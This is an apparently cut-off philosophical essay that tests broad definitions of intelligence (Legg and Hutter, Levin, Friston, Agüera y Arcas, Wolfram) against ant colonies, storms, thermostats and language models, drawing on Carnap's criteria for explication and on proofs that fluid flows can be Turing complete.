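# Does a definition of intelligence that covers ant colonies and weather say anything about language models?

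## The objection and the definitions it targets

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists have mostly defined it with people in mind. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a statement in which 52 experts describe a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Biologists who study cells and engineers who build machines often want a broader definition, and several have proposed definitions based only on what a system does, such as whether it reaches goals, predicts what will happen to it or keeps itself in existence. These broad definitions do not require neurons, life or language, so they can apply to an ant colony, a single cell and, on some readings, a storm. They can also apply to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

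Critics argue that if the word "intelligence" covers ant colonies and weather, we learn nothing about a language model by calling it intelligent. Defenders answer that the broad definitions identify a real quantity, or a mechanism that very different systems share.

### The argument and its gap

The critics' objection has a simple form:

1. A broad definition of intelligence applies to ant colonies and to the weather as well as to language models.
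2. What is true of all these systems cannot distinguish a language model from the rest of them.
3. So to call a language model intelligent, in the sense of the definition, is to say nothing about it.

The opening premise is a claim about particular definitions, so checking it requires reading them. The premise about distinguishing is close to a truth of logic. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a property can fail to separate a thing from some of its companions and still be informative about it. For example, the word "mammal" doesn't distinguish whales from shrews, since both are mammals. Yet someone who learns that a whale is a mammal learns a good deal, such as that it breathes air and suckles its young, because the word rules out fish, which people used to think whales were.

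The argument therefore needs the further premise that the definition excludes nothing and that everything it covers has the property to the same degree. The conclusion follows if this premise is added, but without it a defender can reply in two ways. The defender can name a condition that the definition rules out and that someone might have mistakenly thought a language model was in, or show that ant colonies, storms and language models have the property in very different amounts. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, object on similar grounds to a different view, that intelligence is many separate capacities. They argue that a concept which applies to everything explains nothing.

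In conversation, people usually make this objection by calling the definition "vague", which conflates three faults. A term may have a wide extension, meaning that it applies to many things. It may be vague in the strict sense, meaning that it has borderline cases its definition does not settle. Or it may be empty, meaning that it is true of everything to the same degree and so rules nothing out.

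A phrase can apply widely without being vague or empty. "Weighs more than a kilogram" applies to pianos, planets and most dogs, but it isn't vague, because a set of scales will settle nearly every case. "Has a temperature" applies to soup, glaciers and stars, but it is hardly empty, because bodies differ in temperature and a nurse who reads 39 degrees instead of 37 has learned something. "Is identical with itself" is empty, because it is true of everything and doesn't admit of degrees, yet it isn't vague, because it has no borderline cases. Vagueness by itself does little harm, as the word "bald" shows. Nobody can say how many hairs make the difference, but a witness who reports that the thief was bald has helped the police.

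A critic who shows that a definition of intelligence covers storms has shown only that the definition is broad. To support the objection, the critic must also argue that the definition is uninformative.

### Carnap's tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to judge such definitions other than by whether they match ordinary speech. He did so in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), when the definition of probability was similarly unsettled. He used the term "explication" for replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one for scientific use. He wrote that it makes no good sense to ask whether a proposed replacement is right or wrong, but that one can ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than another. He offered four tests, which Chen (2026) applies to six definitions of intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence*.

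Similarity, the first item on Carnap's list, means that people must be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though he allows considerable differences. His example is "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which lacks similarity entirely, and no amount of precision would make up for that.

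An exact definition states rules for using a concept that tie it to other scientific concepts, as physicists tied temperature to the motion of molecules. Chen criticizes a dictionary definition of intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well" as inexact, since "understand" is no clearer than "intelligence". He adds his own requirement that the key words in comparisons between people and machines should mean the same thing for both. "Memory" doesn't meet this requirement, because one can add more of it to a computer but not to a person.

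A fruitful concept, in Carnap's sense, helps researchers formulate general statements, such as empirical laws. Nobody can be sure in advance that a concept will do this. Simplicity, the remaining criterion, matters least and mainly helps to choose between proposals that do equally well on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap stresses that all four criteria are matters of degree, and that several explications of one concept can coexist for different purposes.

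These tests help separate the three faults. A definition that covers too many things fails, at worst, the test of similarity, and Carnap explicitly lets a definition give up some similarity to gain fruitfulness. A vague definition is not exact enough. An empty one is unfruitful, because no law can link a property to anything else if every object has it in the same amount. The objection about ants and weather is therefore fundamentally that broad definitions are unfruitful, and answering it would take a general statement, preferably a surprising one, that is true of the systems the definition groups together.

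Carnap also distinguished concepts that classify ("warm") from concepts that compare ("warmer than") and concepts that measure ("25 degrees"). Much of the objection's force comes from treating "intelligent" as a classifying concept, which either applies to a thing or doesn't. Some of the broad definitions supply a comparison or a number instead. However, Carnap doubted whether every psychological concept has an adequate numerical replacement, and thought that researchers might find only a good comparative one.

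The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from confusions in ordinary language and disappear once those confusions are cleared up. Someone who is told that ant colonies are intelligent, and replies that this isn't what anybody was asking about ChatGPT, is making Strawson's objection. The objection has some merit. Carnap himself found that the dispute over probability persisted because some writers meant the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, others meant long-run frequency, and no broader concept covered both. People may likewise use "intelligence" to mean either competence at reaching goals or something more like human understanding. If so, a broad definition can be exact and fruitful about competence without answering the question about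 understanding.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict text. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process, so its own output becomes part of the input for later predictions. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools such as search engines. The phrase "next-word predictor" therefore accurately describes the first stage of training but leaves out this later training. The Google researcher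 Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes in *What is Intelligence?* that nobody expected training an excellent next-word predictor to produce a real AI. A model has no metabolism and does not repair itself. When a developer runs it in a loop with tools and a task, people commonly call it an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.

### Goals across environments

Legg and Hutter published the most formal of the broad definitions in 2007. They condensed a collection of informal definitions (about 70, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011)) into the statement that an agent is intelligent to the degree that it can reach its goals in many different environments. To express this mathematically, they used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation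 and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so whoever designs the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns reward.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. The environment tosses two coins, the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a right guess wins a dollar. With fair coins, a player who guesses at random wins a third of the time and one who always says "one head" wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count can notice it and change the guess. Performance in a single game says little about general ability, so the full definition adds up performance over all games:

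Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat only as a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, also a rule, which assigns a probability to each observation and reward. V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which the framework caps at 1. Σ means adding up the results over every environment in E, the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward stays within the cap. The weight w_μ sets how much each environment counts. Υ, the capital Greek upsilon, is the sum, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

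Oldenburg and colleagues leave the weight in the formula above unspecified to show that the formula presupposes a common scale for all environments. Legg and Hutter set the weight, w_μ, to 2 raised to minus the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. The rationale is Occam's razor. An agent that has seen only part of its environment generally does best to bet on the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests reward the same habit. Anyone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is using it, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

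The formula has no term for brains, bodies or consciousness. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, but it does not give them all the same score. Among agents that are not trying to fail, one that acts at random comes last. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many, with a small weight, and the machine could do nothing in the others. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations beats Deep Blue. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. The definition covers a vast range of things but also ranks them by degree, so on paper the charge that it is empty fails.

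Υ gives a system an exact score only on paper, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general and nobody can work out the exact Υ of any real system. A definition can be exact in Carnap's sense and still give engineers nothing they can measure. Others have therefore looked for quantities that experiments can measure, such as search efficiency, which compares a system's search for a solution with blind search.

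### A fixed goal and variable means

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) ask how to define intelligence so that it applies across living things, and possibly machines, without becoming too broad to explain anything. They start from a definition traditionally attributed to the psychologist William James, that intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, reads this as a description of flexible problem-solving. A thirsty person might open the refrigerator, ask a waiter, or, on a desert island, light a fire to attract a ship. The goal stays the same while the means change, and some of the means are new to the person.

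Levin's own examples come from bodies. In cross-section, a newt's kidney tubule is normally a ring of eight to ten cells around a hollow centre. Experimenters have produced newts with extra copies of the genome, which makes their cells larger, and fewer of these cells form the same tubule. When the cells are very large, a single cell bends around itself, leaving the hollow in the middle. The usual tubule depends on communication between cells, while the one-celled version depends on the bending of the cell's internal skeleton, so a different molecular mechanism produces the same structure. Similarly, when barium destroys a flatworm's head, the worm grows a new one that works despite the barium, with changes in the activity of only a handful of genes, even though nothing suggests that its ancestors ever faced this problem.

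In this account, a "goal" is a preferred state that a system moves towards. Engineers used the term this way in the 1940s, and it doesn't imply that the system knows what its goal is. Cells and networks of genes both have goals in this sense. Pezzulo and Levin grade systems by their "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar concentration around it, while a person's can include the price of food in the next century.

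James's phrase "fixed goal" covers a great many systems if a goal is only a preferred state, but "variable means" excludes a good number of them, since a system with only one way of reaching that state does not qualify. James does not specify how many ways a system needs or how new they must be. The definition is therefore broad, and vague about the least intelligent systems, but not empty.

### Prediction

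In the online edition of his book, published by Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's future. His team at Google built prediction software, which suggests the next word on Android keyboards. He did not believe that a bigger version of it would ever solve word problems. Antikythera's *Glossary* to the book adds that intelligences can evolve in relation to one another and form a larger one. The account is functional, meaning that a thing is intelligent because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

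The word "influence" is important here. Chen objects that definitions based on prediction do not explain how predicting well connects with acting well, so he adds an ability to benefit from the predictions. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar point. He said in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab that a brain is for predicting the different futures that could follow from one's own actions and picking the better one. A barometer that predicted tomorrow's weather perfectly but could do nothing about it would fall short.

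He says he did not design his definitions to settle particular cases, such as whether chatbots are intelligent. But when Crockett (2025) asked him directly, in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, he said that modern AI systems are "clearly" intelligent under his definition and that any living system has to be. He takes next-word prediction so seriously because predicting well forces a system to find the rule behind the data. A pupil can memorise the products of one-digit numbers, but there are too many products of three-digit numbers to memorise, so the pupil has to learn a procedure for multiplying. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he does not think that intelligence is a single quantity.

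Agüera y Arcas also holds that intelligence needs life, because modelling and prediction are computations and require something to compute on. This conflicts with calling language models intelligent, since they are not alive by any ordinary standard. He avoids the conflict by widening "life". In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, he includes in it everything that has a function within a mutually sustaining whole, including technology. A kidney is for filtering blood and a cochlear implant is for hearing, while a rock is not for anything. He told Crockett that breaking a rock in half gives you two rocks, but breaking a kidney in half leaves you with no working kidney. His argument is consistent, but it makes the definition depend on the word "function", and a reader who will not call a civilisation's technology alive has no reason to accept both that intelligence needs life and that language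 models are intelligent.

### Staying in existence

The broadest of the well-known accounts comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead et al., 2022) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to generate evidence for its own existence. Anything that lasts in a changing world has a boundary through which its surroundings affect it, and it lasts only while events at that boundary stay predictable and under control. Friston and colleagues describe such a thing as embodying a statistical model of what causes those events. Each event that the model makes probable counts as evidence for the model and so, in a sense, for the thing's continued existence.

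The mathematics runs as follows. Let p(o) be the probability that the model gives to an observation o. The surprise of the observation is −ln p(o), which is large when p(o) is small. Surprise is hard to calculate directly, so the theory works with a quantity that can never be less than the surprise, the variational free energy:

F = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy measures how well the system's beliefs account for its observations, and complexity measures how far those beliefs had to move from their starting point to do so. A system can lower F by changing its beliefs (perception) or its model (learning). When it chooses actions, the corresponding quantity for the future splits into the information the system expects to gain and the value it expects to obtain. Such a system will look for information as well as for what it prefers, so Friston and colleagues count curiosity as part of intelligence.

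This definition risks being empty. Friston and colleagues say that their mathematics applies at any scale, "from rocks to rockstars", and that everything that exists can be described as engaging in inference. If they said nothing more, the objection would succeed, because a description that fits everything rules nothing out. But a footnote grants that rocks are not agents, even if the inside of a rock "knows", in their scare quotes, that its surroundings are cooler than the melting point of rock. They set a stricter standard for the AI that could already generate pictures and prose in 2022. They write that a truly intelligent system of this kind would become curious about its users, and that AI will have moved closer to genuine intelligence when it takes the initiative to ask questions. The theory therefore has a weak version, which covers everything and so does not distinguish a language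 model from a rock, and a strong version, which adds action and curiosity and excludes a great deal. Anyone who cites the definition should say which version they mean.

Nautilus' *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) reports a related idea from a meeting that the cosmologist Marcelo Gleiser held at the Island of Knowledge, his think tank in Tuscany. The philosopher Evan Thompson argued that living intelligence has less to do with solving problems than with having them. An organism has problems because it must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, a process biologists call autopoiesis. The astrophysicist Adam Frank extended the idea to the whole planet, whose living things regulate the atmosphere they depend on. In the reporter's summary of the view that emerged, people are intelligent if the part they play in the living world "keeps the system healthy", and stupid if they consume that world as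 a cancer consumes a body.

This viability definition is broad about size and shape, since it includes forests and planets, but strict about machines. Thompson said that nothing matters to an AI, because an AI is not built out of the consequences of its own actions. He thought the nickname "stochastic parrots" for language models was insulting to parrots. Unlike the other definitions, this one also involves a value judgement. Legg and Hutter once remarked that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. "Keeps the system healthy" looks like an improvement on bare survival, but it is vague in the strict sense, because the definition does not specify the period over which to judge health. Frank's own history of the planet includes an example. Some 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthesis flooded the air with oxygen and poisoned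 most of what was then alive. This was a cancer by the standard of that age, but it later made the ozone layer and animals possible.

### Four cases

None of these accounts sets out to include the weather. The evolutionary biologist Hochberg (2024) comes close in *A Theory of Intelligences*, where he argues that intelligence is a fundamental property of all systems, including physical ones. He sees intelligence in its most "bare-bones" form where the laws of physics produce a local decrease in disorder, but adds that natural physical systems don't set goals, choose among alternative paths or correct errors. He puts physical systems at the base of a hierarchy, followed by artificial systems, living things and then people. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram arrives at weather differently, by claiming that it computes.

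The table below sets the definitions against an ant colony, a storm, a thermostat and a language model. "Given" means that the source states a verdict on the case, or on a class that plainly contains it. "Inferred" means that the verdict follows, more or less securely, from the source's wording. Most of the entries are inferred, and the definers have seldom ruled on weather, although the objection relies heavily on it. The storm verdicts for Agüera y Arcas are a little less secure than the rest, since the *Survival* chapter on Antikythera's site likens life to a vortex, a pattern that exists only in the flux of a larger environment. Thermostats are the standard hard case for any definition that mentions goals. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* records that Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything, and proposed that the answer depends partly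 on the observer.

The definitions differ most on language models. Agüera y Arcas includes them, Friston and colleagues stop short of including them, and Thompson excludes them but includes forests. The objection fails against a definition like Thompson's because its first premise requires the definition to cover language models.

| Definition | Ant colony | Storm | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
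| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals across environments | Inferred: has a score, once an observer specifies its actions and rewards | Inferred: no score unless an observer assigns it actions and rewards | Inferred: very low, a fixed rule for one task | Given: within the intended range, which includes chatbots; no score stated |
| Pezzulo and Levin: fixed goal, variable means | Inferred: yes | Inferred: no, for want of a preferred state | Inferred: has a goal but only one means | Inferred: to some degree, with less flexibility than organisms |
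| Agüera y Arcas: modelling, predicting and influencing one's future | Inferred: yes, since he counts every living system | Inferred: no, for want of a function | Inferred: has a function but predicts nothing | Given: clearly yes |
| Friston and colleagues: generating evidence for one's own existence | Inferred: yes, since they count schools of fish and slime moulds | Inferred: describable as inference, like a rock, but not an agent | Inferred: describable as inference, without curiosity | Given in 2022 for generative AI: not yet genuinely |
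| Viability, as Nautilus reports it: keeping the living system healthy | Inferred: yes, while it sustains itself and its surroundings | Inferred: no | Inferred: no, since it regulates a room and does not maintain itself | Given by Thompson: no |
| Hochberg: resolving uncertainty to reach a result | Inferred: yes, as a living system | Given for physical systems in general: bare-bones only | Inferred: little more than bare-bones, with a goal that its designer set | Given for AI in general: above physical systems, below living ones |

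## Weather: does the definition leave anything out?

The best-known source for the idea that weather might count as intelligent is Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Wolfram noted that people who say the weather has "a mind of its own" are in effect attributing something like intelligence to a moving fluid. He then looked for a general definition of intelligence that would leave the weather out, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

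### Wolfram's argument

In the chapter *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*, Wolfram treats every process, natural or designed, as a computation. A system's present state is the input, the laws that govern it are the program, and its later state is the output.

He then relies on universality. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some are universal, meaning that they can simulate any other Turing machine when given a description of it on the tape. Very simple systems can be universal too. In the system Wolfram calls Rule 110, a row of cells changes colour step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram argued that an endless row of such cells is universal, and Matthew Cook later proved it, as Wolpert and Korbel recount in *What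 does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025).

Wolfram generalised from such cases to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. He asserts that there is essentially one highest level of sophistication and that nearly everything complicated reaches it. By this principle, the weather is at the same level as human brains, because a fluid follows fairly simple rules but behaves in complicated ways. A definition of intelligence as the ability to perform sophisticated computations therefore includes the weather.

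An obvious reply is that real intelligence involves something more, and Wolfram considered three candidates: learning, adaptation and the handling of abstractions. He didn't pick them to be easy targets. By Wolfram's own account, psychologists had offered the first two as general definitions during the twentieth century, and students of animal behaviour had used abstract thinking as their criterion. But once he set aside the details of how people do these things, he found all three in fluids:

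- Water that carves a lasting channel in a solid surface keeps a trace of its past, and the trace affects what the water does later. Wolfram counts this as learning and memory.
- A fluid flowing around a complicated object minimises the energy it dissipates, which he counts as adaptation, since the fluid ends up satisfying a constraint.
- Anyone who regards a system as computing can regard features of the computation as abstract representations of the input.

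Wolfram therefore guessed that no general notion of true intelligence exists, and that any workable definition will have to depend on rather specific details of human intelligence. He thought the same about life. We easily tell living things from other things on Earth because they share an evolutionary history and many chemical details, but every general definition of life, he writes, includes things that nobody considers alive. A definition based on self-reproduction, for example, includes flames.

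The examples are weaker than they look, because Wolfram leaves out the part of each concept that concerns doing better. A pupil who learns to multiply gets more sums right, but a channel doesn't make a river better at anything unless an observer first gives the river a task. A stone that rolls downhill and stops at the bottom also satisfies a constraint. Legg and Hutter's definition and Pezzulo and Levin's both require more than any one of these features, so finding the features in water does not show that either definition covers water.

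Wolfram's conclusion is awkward for anyone who cites him in defence of a broad definition, because he agrees with the critics that general criteria fail to separate us from the weather, and he recommends a narrower definition. He isn't entirely consistent, since he also writes that in computation "or intelligence" we are no more sophisticated than all sorts of natural systems. But there he equates intelligence with computation, a view he gives up when he asks what a workable definition would need.

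The principle also comes close to making the term "sophisticated computation" empty. Wolfram compares the principle with thermodynamics, in which many different complicated motions all count as heat. But heat comes in different amounts, while under his principle every system above a low threshold is equally sophisticated. If we learn that a system's computation is sophisticated, we learn only that the system isn't simple.

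The concept does support one general statement of the kind Carnap asked for. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to follow it through every step. If the principle is right, many complicated systems are irreducible, because the people and computers trying to predict them are no more sophisticated than the systems themselves. Wolfram thinks this, more than chaos, is what makes weather hard to forecast. The statement is surprising and covers a wide range of systems, but it concerns prediction, and a system can be hard to predict without being good at anything.

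### His later view of language models

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT. An untrained neural network with the same structure already computes, so on his principle nothing about ChatGPT is "generally special". Its training on billions of pages of human writing makes it "specifically special", much as our history does for us. He imagines a space of all possible computations, where human minds are close together, animal minds are fairly near them, and the weather is further away. An AI built to do human-like things is close to us. In this picture, a language model differs from a storm in its resemblance to people.

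Wolfram also doubts that language models do much sophisticated computation. He points out that data passes through most neural networks once, from input to output, whereas a Turing machine can go back over its data any number of times. ChatGPT does feed its own text back in. He suspects that this makes it, or would make a larger version, universal in some formal sense, but only if it wrote out an extremely long text listing the successive states of a Turing machine's tape. He presumed that in practice nearly all of its computation was "quite shallow", and he thought that brains specialise in shallow computation too. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses this loop more heavily. Wolfram's 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* still describes the loop as limited in both brains and language models.

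Together, these claims imply that a definition of intelligence as sophisticated computation would rank a thunderstorm above ChatGPT and most human thought. This ranking is a worse failure of Carnap's test of similarity than merely counting the storm as intelligent.

The 2025 essay offers a better candidate. Wolfram says there that if the subject were "computation in general", there wouldn't be much to talk about. Brains take in large amounts of data and decide what to do next by finding regularities that let them "jump ahead" of events without simulating every detail. Somebody who sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella has jumped ahead, whereas the storm takes an hour to produce an hour of weather. Language contains many regularities of this kind. In Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he says that language models showed language to be easier to predict than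 people had thought, while scientific problems run into irreducibility. Jumping ahead is a fairly general ability that language models have and storms lack, and it can be described without mentioning people, so it counts against his 2002 guess. He adds, though, that the right way to generalise from examples tends to mean the way people would do it.

### Can a fluid compute?

So far, the case for putting the weather at the top level rests on the principle, which Wolfram describes as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. Insofar as the principle is a definition, it can't be evidence that storms and brains have anything in common. Mathematicians have proved a more definite result about fluids.

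*Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) proved that a steady flow of a fluid without viscosity can be Turing complete, which means it can simulate a universal Turing machine. The construction first turns the machine's tape into a position. It takes the symbols to the right of the machine's reading head, replaces every 1 with a 2, and reads the result as a fraction in base 3, so the symbols 1, 0, 1 become 0.202, which is 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27, or 20/27. The symbols on the left give a second number in the same way, and the machine's internal state goes into the same string, so a single point in a square records everything about the machine at a given moment.

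A Turing machine changes only a few symbols at each step and then moves along the tape. Around 1990, the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that this is equivalent to cutting the square that contains the point into finitely many blocks, then stretching, squeezing and moving them. Cardona and colleagues extended this operation to a smooth transformation of a disk. They then built a flow in which a particle that leaves the disk travels around a loop and returns to the place where the transformation sends it, so each lap performs one step of the computation. The machine halts if and only if a particle that starts at the point for its input eventually enters a certain region. No algorithm can tell in general whether a Turing machine will halt, so none can tell in general whether the particle will enter that region.

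This flow is a long way from the atmosphere. It exists on a three-dimensional sphere, and Cardona and colleagues chose the way of measuring distance in part of that sphere so that the flow would satisfy the equations for a frictionless fluid. They also worked out what viscosity does to it. Suppose that the fluid has viscosity ν and starts out moving M times as fast as in the original frictionless flow. By time t, a particle has gone only as far as the original flow would have carried it in the time

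τ = (M/ν)(1 − e^(−νt))

which never reaches M/ν, however long one waits. The particle completes a limited number of laps, and the computation stops there.

Later proofs removed some of these restrictions. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) includes a Turing complete flow in ordinary three-dimensional space, again without viscosity. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes steady flows that can carry out any computation at any viscosity, because the friction term in the equations is zero for these flows. The proof requires deforming the geometry of the space, generally by a large amount, and leaves open whether flows that change over time could do the same.

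In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics that included nine related manuscripts on fluids that an outside force stirs. As *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the result, a procedure converts any Turing machine and its input into a smooth force. The force acts on a viscous fluid that starts at rest, and a marked particle reaches a fixed region if and only if the machine halts. One can pick the desired flow U first and then calculate the force that would produce it:

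f = ∂U/∂t + (U·∇)U − νΔU

Nobody picks the forces on the atmosphere in this way. They come from sunlight, gravity and the rotation of the Earth.

Precision is a more serious obstacle than viscosity. In a square one metre wide, the fiftieth symbol on the tape shifts the particle's position by 2/3^50 metres, or about 3 × 10^−24 metres, which is hundreds of millions of times smaller than a proton. Air cannot store such a digit because its molecules are in constant random motion. The manuscripts of 2026 also need exact positions. The flow in *Towards a Fluid computer* tolerates only errors that shrink fast enough with distance, and Dyhr and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances can easily destroy Turing completeness.

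Wolpert and Korbel add that these flows do less than a computer. The particle's arrival shows that a machine has halted, perhaps with an output specified beforehand. Finding an unknown output would require a separate flow for every candidate answer and a second system to monitor them all.

The proofs therefore establish that the equations for fluids don't prevent fluids from computing. They don't show that any storm is a universal computer. Even if one were, that would tell us little about what it actually computes, just as a laptop that can run any chess program that fits in its memory isn't playing chess unless it is running one.

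### A bucket of water

Real water has done a modest computation in an experiment. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka hung a transparent tank of water over an overhead projector and made ripples with four LEGO motors, as Dragicevic describes in *analog computer*. A camera recorded the ripples and sent the data to a perceptron, which is about the simplest program that can learn. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

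Fernando and Sojakka first used a problem that no perceptron can solve unaided: answering yes when exactly one of two switches is on. With both switches off, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each weight must exceed the threshold, since one switch alone should produce a yes. The two weights together then also exceed it, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both switches are on. The perceptron succeeded when the water was between it and the switches. The ripples the camera recorded with both inputs on were not simply the sum of the ripples from each, so the perceptron had more than two numbers to work with.

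The harder task was to tell a spoken "zero" from a spoken "one". Heil (2021), summarizing the work, reports that the researchers recorded one person saying each word 20 times and converted the sound into frequencies for the motors. The perceptron reached about 99 percent accuracy with the water and 75 percent on the raw input. Both figures are for the recordings it was trained on, so they are weak evidence of how well the set-up would have handled a new voice.

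The water improved the result, because the same perceptron did much worse without it. But all the learning took place in the perceptron's weights, and people chose both the task and the way of turning sound into vibration. The theory behind the experiment also separates the medium from the readout. According to *Computational Models for Generic Cortical*, a sufficiently complex circuit or other medium, once disturbed, is likely to hold a good deal of information about its recent inputs. Whether it is useful for a particular task depends on whether a readout can extract the information that task needs. The same ripples could serve another task if someone trained another readout. The ability to recognise "zero" therefore belongs to the tank, the camera and the trained perceptron together, and a puddle in the rain lacks it because it has no camera or trained perceptron.

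### Can anything be read as running any program?

Some philosophers have argued that calling the weather a computer is even easier to justify, because an observer can read any program into any object. Hilary Putnam gave a proof of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He was arguing against functionalism, a theory he had once championed, which holds that having a mind means having the right program-like organisation.

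Suppose we want to show that a storm runs a certain program for four minutes, and that the program alternates between two states, A and B. A storm never returns to exactly the same physical condition, so we can call its conditions in the four minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the storm goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. The same trick works for a rock, and for a finite stretch of any program that takes no input.

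John Searle reached a similar conclusion in his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements matched the structure of the program. He inferred that computation is not a physical feature of the world, and that a thing computes only relative to someone who interprets it as computing.

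If everything performs every computation, the weather would meet any definition of intelligence that mentions only computation. A language model would meet it too, but for reasons that aren't specific to language models.

Wolpert and Korbel accept a limited version of the point. A computer's designers decide in advance which physical states stand for which symbols, but nobody has done this for a cell or a turbulent flow, and different choices give different computations. Any natural system that can act as a universal Turing machine can count as running infinitely many different programs, depending on which of its starting states a scientist considers. So the question is which of these interpretations are legitimate.

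David Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He pointed out that a program specifies both what happens in a given run and what would have happened if the machine had been in a different state or received a different input. Putnam's definitions cover only the states that the storm actually went through, not what it would have done from any other state, so under them the storm matches only a recording of one run of the program.

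Chalmers saw that this reply was not enough. A rock with a clock and a dial attached can satisfy the requirement for a simple program without input. The clock keeps moving, each setting of the dial stands for a different starting point, and an observer can label the combinations so that every possible run matches the program. He therefore also required the physical system to have a separate part for each part of the program's state. If the state consists of a hundred bits, the system must have a hundred corresponding parts, and each must affect the others as the program specifies. A hundred bits have about 10^30 possible combinations, and the system would have to move from every one of them to the next state the program specifies. An ordinary rock has no chance of meeting that condition for a program chosen in advance.

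Wolpert and Korbel's formal definition likewise covers runs that never happen. Let y be a state of the abstract machine and φ(y) the set of physical states that stand for y. Let g be the rule by which the machine changes between times t and t′, and f the law by which the physical system changes. The physical system emulates the machine only if, for every y,

f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))

Whenever the system starts in a physical condition that stands for y, it must end in one that stands for whatever y turns into.

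Chalmers accepted that every physical system implements some computation, so his reply allows that storms compute something. A storm has a rich causal structure. If the air over one town had been warmer, the wind over the next would have been different. The storm therefore arguably implements a computation that describes its own flow, much like the one a forecasting program approximates. Since everything computes something, saying that a system computes can be informative only if we specify which computation, and only if the interpretation isn't contrived.

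Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. They have one procedure for translating a chess position into a state of the water, and another for translating the resulting splashes into a move. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes testing such a claim by asking whether the waterfall helps choose the move. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs about as much time and memory. If so, the translation procedures do all the computation needed to choose the move.

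Wolpert and Korbel impose a similar condition when they require that the encoding and decoding do no non-trivial computation. One way to enforce this is to require that translation time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. That limit suits problems that can grow without bound. An ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so for chess it is more useful to compare how much computation it actually takes to play with and without the supposed player.

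### A storm and a language model at chess

Suppose we agree, before a storm arrives, on a code that uses wind readings at noon to pick a chess move, with one square for a piece to leave and another for it to reach. There are 4,032 such pairs of squares, and only 20 of them are legal moves at the start of a game. If every pair is equally likely, the readings will produce a legal first move about once in 200 attempts, and a sensible one less often.

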